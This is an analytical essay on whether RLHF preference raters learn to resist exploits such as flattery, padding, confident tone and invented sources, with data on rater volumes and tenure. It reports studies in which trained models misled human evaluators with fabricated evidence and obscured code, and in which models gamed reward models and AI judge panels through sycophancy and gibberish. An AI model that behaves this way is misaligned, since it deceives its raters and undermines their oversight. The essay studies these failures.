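# Whether preference raters see exploits often enough, and with enough correction, to resist them

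## How people's preferences train a model, and the argument about exposure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The method's core intuition, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

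The people who make these judgments are called preference raters. An answer can win their approval by being long, sounding confident or agreeing with the user's beliefs, even when this doesn't make the answer better. A feature that repeatedly wins approval this way is called an exploit. Whether raters learn to resist exploits may depend on how often they encounter one and then find out that they were fooled.

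### From two answers to a trained model

Training starts with a model that developers have already tuned on example prompts and answers to follow instructions. The model writes two answers to one prompt, such as a question about a tax form, and a rater reads both and records which is better. This makes one comparison. In some interfaces the rater also records how much better the answer is, and Lambert describes scales of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the result to a win and a loss. The rater has to choose even if both answers are wrong, so the winner may not be correct.

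A person cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers build a substitute. They fit a second model, the reward model, to a large set of comparisons. It gives every answer a score, and the fitting adjusts those scores until they predict the raters' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into chances of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

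Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. When they are equal, A has an even chance of winning, and when r_A is one point higher, A wins about 73% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that this step ideally makes an answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak, the scores can change the model a lot.

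Then the loop starts again. The changed model has new habits, which the old comparisons cover poorly, so developers send fresh answers back to raters. Lambert gives a six-week contract with weekly deliveries as a typical arrangement, and counts 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. An experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) shows why a fixed substitute goes stale. Training against a stand-in grader at first raised the score that an expert grader gave, but within a few hundred steps the model was over-optimising, gaining with the stand-in at the expert's expense. (The "expert" was itself a strong language model.)

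### Why a shared error grows

If two answers are equally good but one opens by telling the user how right they are, careful raters split evenly between them. The split stays even if every rater presses the wrong button one time in ten, because the mistakes go both ways. If one answer is better and careful raters would choose it 70% of the time, the same error rate lowers that to 66%, so raters still favor the better answer, but by a smaller margin.

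Flattery works differently. If a fifth of the judgments come from raters whom it sways, and it adds 15 percentage points to the flattering answer's chance of winning those judgments, that answer wins 53% of the time overall instead of 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do the same arithmetic for errors caused by strain on the raters. The extra three points raise the flattering answer's score about 0.12 above that of an answer that deserves the same score. Training then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1. A model that flattered in half of its answers to this prompt would then flatter in 77% of them. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the effect in working systems is still unknown.

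Hiring more raters does not remove the three points, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a set of instructions may also err together. In the same authors' example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that disagreement can be treated as random error only if raters understand the task in the same way and hold stable views, and the interface does not distort what they report.

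Real reward models do show this kind of bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. They generated 64 answers per question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Drawing more answers and keeping the top-scoring one made agreement with the error more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The experiment measured reward models, not raters. The paper links the results to raters through a theorem that assumes unlimited comparison data.

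The contrast between random and shared error is not absolute, because with enough random error a reward model seems to fall back on surface features. Reward models do tolerate a lot of noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports one that stayed competitive with a quarter of its labels corrupted at random. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), halving the margin between winning and losing answers took random swaps in 16% of the labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. But when half the labels were swapped, which left no information in the data, the scores tended to follow the length of the answer.

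Training amplifies a shared error only when the model can turn that error into reward. Otherwise the error behaves much like noise, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies of faulty graders, though it can still do harm. Wrong reference answers modelled on an AI's own mistakes lowered accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points at a noise rate of 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. An error that the model can exploit may also have to earn reward fairly reliably before training amplifies it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an automatic checker rigged to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Training collapsed when the trick worked every time, but when it worked half the time, the model stopped using it and learned almost normally. This is encouraging for raters who catch an exploit only now and then, but they may do worse than the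 rigged checker, because it still rewarded right answers and a human rater might not.

### Who does the judging

In the classic form of preference rating, the raters are paid contractors. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both released in 2026, Anthropic describes hiring workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). Such workers follow detailed instructions that the buyer and the vendor agree on beforehand, with many priorities and corner cases.

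Hired professionals are a newer and more expensive workforce. Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Much of their work is writing. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who found work through the company Mercor. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria for such an answer. A single task took hours. On her next project, she graded chatbot conversations on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions.

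Ordinary users also judge replies when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two versions, or vote on Arena, a public site for comparing models. Lambert notes that some companies may train on this feedback while others use it only to rank their models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family and says that the company trains on users' chats. Users have usually written the prompt themselves, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes matters worse, because a person with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

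AI graders now do a good deal of the judging, though Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In the simplest arrangement, a language model replaces the human rater and picks the better answer. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites results in which this matched human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, but warns that the AI judge's biases can distort training.

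Another arrangement uses written criteria, or rubrics. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) describe an AI grader that decides, yes or no, whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, with negative weights for faults, divided by the total of the positive weights. Grading a thousand tasks from a medical set cost $133 with a leading model and 45 cents with a small open one, which is less than any human rater would charge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports as signs that developers use such rewards in large-scale training. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so no judge is needed.

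People still choose between answers where quality is partly a matter of taste, test for safety, and write the criteria that AI graders use. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision wherever automatic checks are unavailable. If a professional writes a criterion that rewards an exploit, that one mistake affects every answer the AI grader scores against it.

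### The sceptical argument

An exposure is one comparison in which a given exploit is present, whether or not the rater notices it. It becomes a corrected exposure if the rater then learns that the judgment was wrong, and why. Resistance means getting better at telling exploiting answers from good ones, which is more than approving fewer answers of every kind. In these terms, the argument that raters stay vulnerable runs:

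1. A rater becomes resistant to an exploit only through repeated corrected exposures to it.
2. A rater makes a limited number of comparisons before leaving the work.
3. Any one exploit appears in few of those comparisons.
4. Correction is rare.
5. Fatigue, and long gaps between one encounter and the next, erode what the rater does learn.
6. So individual raters do not, as a rule, become resistant.

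One reason to expect little correction is that developers pay for a rater's choice because they don't already know which answer people would prefer, so often nobody can mark the choice wrong. Work can also end abruptly, as it did for Katya, whose first project stopped two days after she joined. The three claims about quantity also compound, so the number of corrected exposures can be very small even if none of the claims is extreme.

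However, the argument depends mostly on its first premise. If raters can learn from a written warning, or from reading many answers without being corrected, then a low count of corrected exposures is only weak evidence that they can't resist exploits.

### The case that raters do learn

Some raters make thousands of comparisons, so they see even an uncommon exploit many times. Repeats are also likely because developers want fresh answers from the model in training, and one family of models has its own recurring habits. Training also amplifies exploits that succeed. In the flattery example, it raised the flattering answer from half of the model's output to about three-quarters. The most damaging exploits may therefore be the ones that raters see most.

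Raters could also become more skilled through familiarity, without a teacher. Someone who reads AI writing all day may come to recognise padding or unearned confidence, as an editor does. Raters can also correct themselves by looking up a doubtful claim and finding it false.

Guidelines are an even easier way to teach raters about exploits. If one reviewer spots an exploit and adds a paragraph about it to the instructions, every rater on the project can know about it the next morning without having fallen for it. The buyer and vendor can do this in the early weeks of a data contract, which Lambert describes as a time for calibration.

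Partial resistance can also be useful. If half of the swayed raters in the flattery example learned to discount it, the lean would drop from 3 points to 1.5, and training would multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of 3.3.

A sceptic can reply that when an exploit is so common that both answers contain it, the rater sees it constantly but has nothing to contrast it with, so the choice between them carries no information about it. Guidelines also cover only the exploits that somebody has already found and decided to include. Lambert puts sycophancy among the biases that often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters, but finds verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and mitigate. The argument from familiarity is harder to dismiss without evidence, because it depends on whether uncorrected practice improves judgment or only makes people faster and more confident.

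### Counting corrected exposures

The quantities in the sceptical argument fit into one line:

K = N × p × c

K is the number of corrected exposures that one rater gets to one exploit. N is the number of comparisons the rater makes while the models being compared still produce the exploit. N stops growing when the rater leaves or when a new version of the model no longer produces the exploit, whichever happens first. p is the share of these N comparisons that contain the exploit, and c is the share of those exposures that somebody corrects.

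Each exploit has its own K, so a rater can be well practised at catching padding but new to catching invented citations. K is a product, so it is zero whenever c is zero, however long the rater stays. The formula leaves out unaided practice and written guidelines, which is why the opposing case relies on them heavily. The formula also doesn't specify how large K must be before a rater becomes resistant, or how quickly the effect fades.

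K is also an average, so it doesn't show what share of raters never have a corrected exposure. If these exposures arrive at random, that share is about e^−K. An average of one per rater would leave 37% of them with none.

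## What counts as an exploit, and what counts as resistance

Counting how often raters are corrected after seeing an exploit requires a rule for telling exploits from ordinary disagreements. A feature of a response is an exploit if it wins approval without improving the quality raters are meant to judge. On a paid project, the guidelines define that quality. A warm tone isn't an exploit if the guidelines ask for warmth, but it is one if it wins votes for a wrong answer about tax.

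In an ideal test, researchers would write two equally good answers, add the feature to one and show the pair to many raters. If raters chose that answer clearly more than half the time, on this prompt and others, the feature would be an exploit.

### Slips, tastes and faulty reward models

A rater who misreads an answer, or picks one without a real preference, will often choose differently when shown the same pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items for this reason. In PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found that scores differed by 15 points or more on about a fifth of the pairs of similar prompts. Such errors are random and mostly cancel out.

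We can distinguish an exploit from a taste by whether the rater would stand by the choice after learning everything relevant about both answers. A rater who likes bullet points will still like them after hearing that the content is identical, but one who chose an answer for its citation will probably switch on learning that the source doesn't exist. This is a more useful test than showing raters the same items again, which doesn't separate exploits from tastes because a rater who always falls for the longer answer is also consistent.

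Length is harder to classify. *compar:IA* (2026), from the team behind the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that a bias toward long or confident answers is hard to separate from what users really want. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose between pieces of legal work that a model had written at deliberately different levels of quality, and the better ones were usually longer. In 300 pairs, the researchers rewrote the weaker piece to reverse which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance tracked length, assuming that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it. They note that this need not be a bias, since careful legal work covers more edge cases and takes more words.

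A reward model can also have faults that no rater shares. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) scrambled a language model's output by swapping its word fragments for others, and trained the model to make the scrambled text score well. The reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark gave this text average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 in two versions of the attack, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5. Random strings scored below zero, so the attack had found specific patterns that raise the score. Any rater would reject such text at once, so better raters can't prevent this fault, although new comparisons that include the gibberish might.

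### Whether a rater could discover the mistake

Raters can notice some exploits on a second look, such as padding, heavy formatting and flattery. They can catch others, such as an invented source or a misquoted passage, only by checking. A third group, such as programs that fail only on unusual inputs, stays hidden for the whole time the rater has to work on the answer.

A rater working alone could learn to catch padding or invented sources, but not hidden bugs, because approving a broken program seems correct until someone else points out the bug. What a rater can learn to catch also depends on working conditions, since an invented source is easy to discover with a search engine and ten minutes but impossible to discover with neither.

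Experts favor longer answers too. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians between answers from 13 models. The answers they preferred were systematically longer, even though long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% against 24%). Harder cases may explain part of that gap. In the 5,168 choices with complete ratings, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the preferred answer slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

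The evidence seems too weak to conclude that exploits decided half of these votes, since clarity and completeness are real virtues in a medical answer. The clinicians also rarely chose an answer they had rated less accurate (2.1% of choices) or more harmful (4.0%) than its rival. The paper reports that the chosen answer had no advantage in accuracy in 39% of choices and none in harmlessness in 46%, but most of these were ties, so the clinicians had to choose on some other basis. However, the same clinicians supplied both the ratings and the choices, so an error that fooled them would not show up in either.

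Expertise seems to help raters resist exploits. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), expert annotators showed less bias toward long answers than crowd workers did, and GPT-4 showed the most bias.

**Flattery.** Mild flattery wins approval, but adding more seems to gain little or nothing. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering replies 9% higher in quality than other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. If a project asks raters which answer is more useful, choosing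 one because it makes them feel understood is a mistake.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same assistant. Participants rated the version instructed to put accuracy first lower on respect and satisfaction than the ordinary version. They rated the two versions instructed to flatter no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users most of the time. In separate tests, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. The participants never rated those exchanges, so the study doesn't show that they preferred wrong answers. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone.

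People can recognise strong flattery when asked about it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people replies to accounts of personal and work conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to gushing. Participants noticed the difference, and at the most flattering levels they trusted the assistant less and thought it less competent. This supports classing flattery as an exploit that is visible on a second look. But the researchers asked directly whether the assistant was siding with the user just to please, which drew more attention to the flattery than an ordinary comparison does.

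A visible feature, such as a confident tone, can also hide a mistake that takes checking to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed models to answer more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowd workers found with those that experts found. The crowd workers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive, seemingly because the tone made them less likely to look for errors. *Style Over Substance* also reports that its crowd workers did little fact-checking, so raters may often miss exploits that they could have found.

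### A direct test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether ordinary-looking RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. It used two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems.

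The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from people's evaluations of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from votes on Arena. For programming, the team rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five evaluators judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted as right.

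| Task and source of reward | False positive rate, before and after RLHF | All errors, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on reading answers from both models. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

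The reading model's invented evidence became more convincing after RLHF, and its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. The evaluators had the passage, so they could in principle have caught an invented quotation. But an average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An evaluator with three minutes could read about a fifth of it, so the time limit often made the exploit impossible to discover.

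The programs became harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. A model that the team trained directly on correctness misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was realistic. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable for the model during training. The reward models never saw the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the Arena set-up, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model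 and had it reason step by step. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts either.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces answers this misleading. It weakens the finding about human evaluators less, because they did approve more of the wrong answers, however the model came to write them. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and reran only one of the three set-ups, so it is still unclear how much well-built RLHF would mislead evaluators.

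The experiment also didn't study learning. Wen and colleagues made sure that no evaluator saw the same question twice, because a second encounter might improve the judgment. The evaluators judged single answers as right or wrong, whereas preference raters usually compare two.

### Telling resistance from suspicion

A falling false positive rate can be a sign of resistance or of a rater who approves less of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of quality, and that the rater approves if the impression is above some threshold. Good answers make a better impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

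d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of good answers that the rater approves, and F, the false positive rate, is the share of exploiting answers that the rater approves. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Raising the threshold lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged.

A rater who approves 90% of good answers and 60% of exploiting ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. The table compares two ways this rater could change. Its fourth column assumes that half of the answers are good. Its last column gives the chance that the rater chooses a good answer when it appears next to an exploiting one. Under the theory, this chance is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

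| The example rater | Approves good / exploiting answers | d′ | Correct on single answers | Correct in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% / 60% | 1.03 | 65% | 77% |
| More suspicious | 75% / 36% | 1.03 | 70% | 77% |
| More resistant | 90% / 30% | 1.81 | 80% | 90% |

A rater who becomes more suspicious of every answer gets no better at telling good answers from exploiting ones. The rater's false positive rate falls by 24 points and accuracy on single answers rises, and either change alone could be mistaken for learning, but the rater now rejects a quarter of the good answers. Being suspicious of every answer doesn't help in comparisons, because the rater still has to choose one.

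Raters can also become suspicious of a feature itself. A rater who has been fooled by an invented source may start marking down every answer with citations, even when the citations are real. A test that contains only invented sources would count this as a success. A fair test also needs good answers with the same feature, just as *JudgmentBench* needed pairs in which the better answer was the shorter one.

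The same reasoning applies to Wen and colleagues' results. More trust alone could have raised the false positive rate. But in the first reading set-up the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers, while someone who approves everything misjudges only the wrong ones. If about half the answers were wrong, the evaluators must also have become worse at telling right from wrong answers. The answers had changed, and that alone could explain the decline, because d′ depends on both the rater and the answers being rated. A project that wants to know whether its raters are learning has to test them on material of constant difficulty.

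Measuring resistance this way takes many judgments. If the example rater judged 100 good and 100 exploiting answers before the change and the same number after it, the gain of 0.78 would have a margin of error of about 0.6 in either direction. At 12 judgments an hour for 29 hours a week, the rater would need more than a week to judge those 400 answers, which would test resistance to only one exploit.

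### Agreement and selection

Agreement among raters is much easier to measure than d′, but it doesn't show that they resist exploits. If every rater prefers the longer answer, they agree perfectly and are all wrong whenever the shorter one is better. *JudgmentBench* warns that expert judges, too, may agree because they respond to the same surface cues.

Majority voting reduces the approval of exploits if each rater approves them less than half the time, and increases it if each approves them more than half the time. For example, if five raters each approve 30% of exploiting answers, independently of one another, a majority approves 16%. If each approves 60%, a majority approves 68%.

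Panels of AI judges can also fail this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, with rewards from several AI evaluators. The model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the panel's approval kept rising. The model had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators approved even though the solutions were wrong.

Measuring raters by agreement can also penalize resistance. If four raters accept an invented source and a fifth looks it up and rejects it, the fifth is the outlier, and a project that drops outliers would lose the only rater who caught the exploit.

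A rater pool can also improve without anyone in it learning. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial of ten questions each. For programming they hired 20 and kept 10. They dismissed people who were too inaccurate, agreed with the model blindly, worked carelessly or seemed to be pasting in answers from ChatGPT. Suppose half of a pool approves 80% of exploiting answers and the other half approves 40%, so the pool's false positive rate is 60%. If the weaker half leaves, the rate drops to 40%, although the remaining raters are as easy to fool as before. The same thing can happen when raters leave by choice, so a project can only detect learning by following the same people over time.

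## How many comparisons one rater makes before leaving

A rater must make many comparisons to have many corrected exposures to an exploit. In the formula K = N × p × c, N is the number of comparisons a rater makes while the models still produce the exploit. Averages in published projects range from about three comparisons per person to more than a thousand, and the busiest raters have made several thousand each.

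### Volumes in published projects

Early RLHF projects relied on small groups of contractors. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They thank 36 contractors by name, so the average would be about 1,800 each if nobody else took part. For OpenAI's model that answers questions by searching the web, 56 contractors made 21,548 comparisons, an average of about 385 each (*WebGPT*, 2021).

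Comparisons per rater are harder to count for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers settles 6 pairs and ranking nine settles 36, so the average contractor could be credited with between 5,000 and 30,000 comparisons. The number of ranking tasks, about 825 per contractor, is a better guide to experience, because someone who ranks nine answers has read only nine answers.

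Anthropic's early data came from workers who chatted with its models and chose between two replies at each turn, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The public version contains 169,352 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives the number of workers as 115, while *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives 143. The average is therefore about 1,470 comparisons per worker by the first count, or 1,180 by the second.

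Volunteers who vote on Arena make far fewer comparisons. Chiang and colleagues, who run the site, counted 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by January 2024. For May 2023 to August 2024, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or 3.7 each, in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The site derives these identifiers from network addresses, so someone who votes at home and at work may count twice, and colleagues who share a connection may count once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports millions of participants and just over 3 million votes, so the average seems to have stayed low.

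The newer paid datasets have many more raters than the early ones, and each rater makes fewer comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism* introduces Community Alignment, for which 3,603 people in five countries repeatedly chose the best of four answers. The median rater made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, an older collection of chatbot ratings. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged pairs of answers. The released dataset has 40,476 pairs, each with three to five independent judgments, or an average of 19 to 32 judgments per person. Elhassan and colleagues (2026) analysed choices by clinicians, who made at most 36 each on average.

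| Project | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (history) | 36 or more | 64,832 | up to 1,800 |
| WebGPT, 2021 (history) | 56 | 21,548 | 385 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (history) | about 40 | 33,000 rankings | 825 rankings |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 (history) | 115 or 143 | 169,352 | 1,470 or 1,180 |
| Arena, to January 2024 (history) | 90,051 | 243,329 | 2.7 |
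| Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 (history) | 491,867 | 1,795,852 | 3.7 |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | over 6,400 | 121,000 to 202,000 | 19 to 32 |
| Clinicians' choices, 2026 | 736 or more | 26,804 | up to 36 |

These averages understate how much some raters did. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs where the raters disagreed strongly or anyone rejected both answers. A rater may also work for several buyers. Scale AI supplied most of the HelpSteer3 raters, and someone who made 25 judgments for Nvidia could have made thousands for other customers.

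The drop from more than a thousand comparisons per rater to a few dozen also partly reflects different purposes. PRISM and Community Alignment spread the work across many raters to capture how people differ. A company that wants consistent judgments has reason to use fewer raters and have each make more comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists, but none of these companies seems to publish how many comparisons each rater makes for its current models.

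### The few who do most of the work

The average number of comparisons per rater is misleading if a few people make most of the comparisons. When Bai and colleagues identified their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data collected by then. If that split had held for the whole public dataset, each of the 20 would have made about 6,800 comparisons and each of the others about 300, so almost nobody would have been close to the average.

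The other early projects were similarly uneven:

- **WebGPT.** The top five contractors provided about half of all the data, which included model answers that the contractors wrote themselves. If they also made half of the comparisons, that is about 2,150 each, against 210 for each of the other 51.
- **Reddit summaries.** In the training part of the released data, each of the five most active workers made at least 5,373 comparisons, according to *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) looked at a subset in which both summaries came from models that hadn't yet gone through RLHF. There the ten busiest workers averaged about 2,330 comparisons and the next thirty about 490.
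- **Arena.** Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes between models that didn't change during the study. That is about 70 votes each, while the remaining 99% averaged 2.5.

Community Alignment shows no sign of such a core. Its mean of 65 comparisons per rater is slightly below its median of 67, and a few very busy raters would have pulled the mean well above the median. The same is true of PRISM. So concentration isn't inevitable, although it seems common when a project lets its most willing workers continue.

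The core matters because a reward model learns from comparisons, and each comparison counts equally whoever makes it. Under the 80% assumption, the average worker on Anthropic's data made 1,200 to 1,500 comparisons, but the average comparison came from a worker who made about 5,500. On average, that worker had already made about 2,700 by then. This supports the case that raters learn, since most of the training data would come from people with far more practice than the average worker.

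Concentrating the work among a few core raters also means that each one's weaknesses affect more of the data. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average. A core rater who never learns to discount a confident tone can repeat that mistake in thousands of comparisons, while an occasional rater with the same weakness affects only a few hundred.

The core raters aren't a random sample of the workforce either. Stiennon and colleagues kept the workers who performed well and fired those who performed worst, judging them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Bai and colleagues picked long-term workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They didn't filter workers by the quality of their choices, and later found that their own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63%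 of the time. A rater with a large N in such a project is therefore persistent and writes well, but doesn't necessarily have good judgment.

### How long raters stay

No developer or vendor seems to publish a turnover rate for preference raters. The closest measurement comes from volunteers. Chen and colleagues found that 24,508 of the roughly 398,000 Arena identifiers that voted on pairs of unchanging models, about 6%, appeared over a period of at least a month. These identifiers cast 29% of the votes but averaged only about 15 each. Some voters who seemed to leave may have come back under another identifier, since network addresses can change.

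There is only indirect evidence of how many comparisons paid raters make before leaving. The WebGPT team gave prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours and later surveyed everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, a threshold meant to exclude people who dropped out during the trial or soon after. At ten minutes per comparison, 32 tasks take a little over five hours. The team ran the survey three times and received 41 responses, some from the same people. That averages fewer than 14 responses per round from a workforce of 56, so either many contractors completed few tasks or many ignored the survey.

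Commercial contracts can be short even when a rater wants to stay. The typical arrangement described in Lambert's textbook lasts six weeks. Katya, the content marketer working through Mercor, lost her first project after two days and had a different kind of task on the next. Cancellation and reassignment can make a worker start over in this way, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it happens.

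*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, provides more systematic evidence on working conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week and earned $15 an hour, or $22,620 over a full year. By comparison, Community Alignment paid its raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

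Of the workers, 66% also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

These conditions give workers good reasons to leave. In the survey, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, 25% relied on public assistance and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. But the survey's summary doesn't include data on how long people stay, and a worker with few alternatives may put up with bad conditions for years.

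A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so it may have reached more dissatisfied workers than a random sample would. It also covers many kinds of data work, including rating search results. Its figure of 29 hours is therefore a reasonable guide to a preference rater's week, but not a direct measurement.

### Tenure on a platform, a project and a task

A rater's length of stay can be measured in three ways. A rater may spend two years on a platform, three months of that on one project, and two weeks of those three months comparing answers from one family of models. Only those two weeks build familiarity with how those models tend to answer. The rest of the time may make the rater faster, or better at following guidelines, without exposing them to any of the exploits those models produce.

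Switching between tasks seems to be common. In the AWU-CWA survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly assigned tasks they were not adequately trained for. That would be surprising if most of them did the same task month after month.

Raters also do work other than comparisons within a project. The WebGPT contractors wrote 6,209 model answers at about 15 minutes each and made 21,548 comparisons at about 10 minutes each, so writing took roughly 30% of their working time. Writing answers may sharpen a rater's judgment, but it doesn't add to N.

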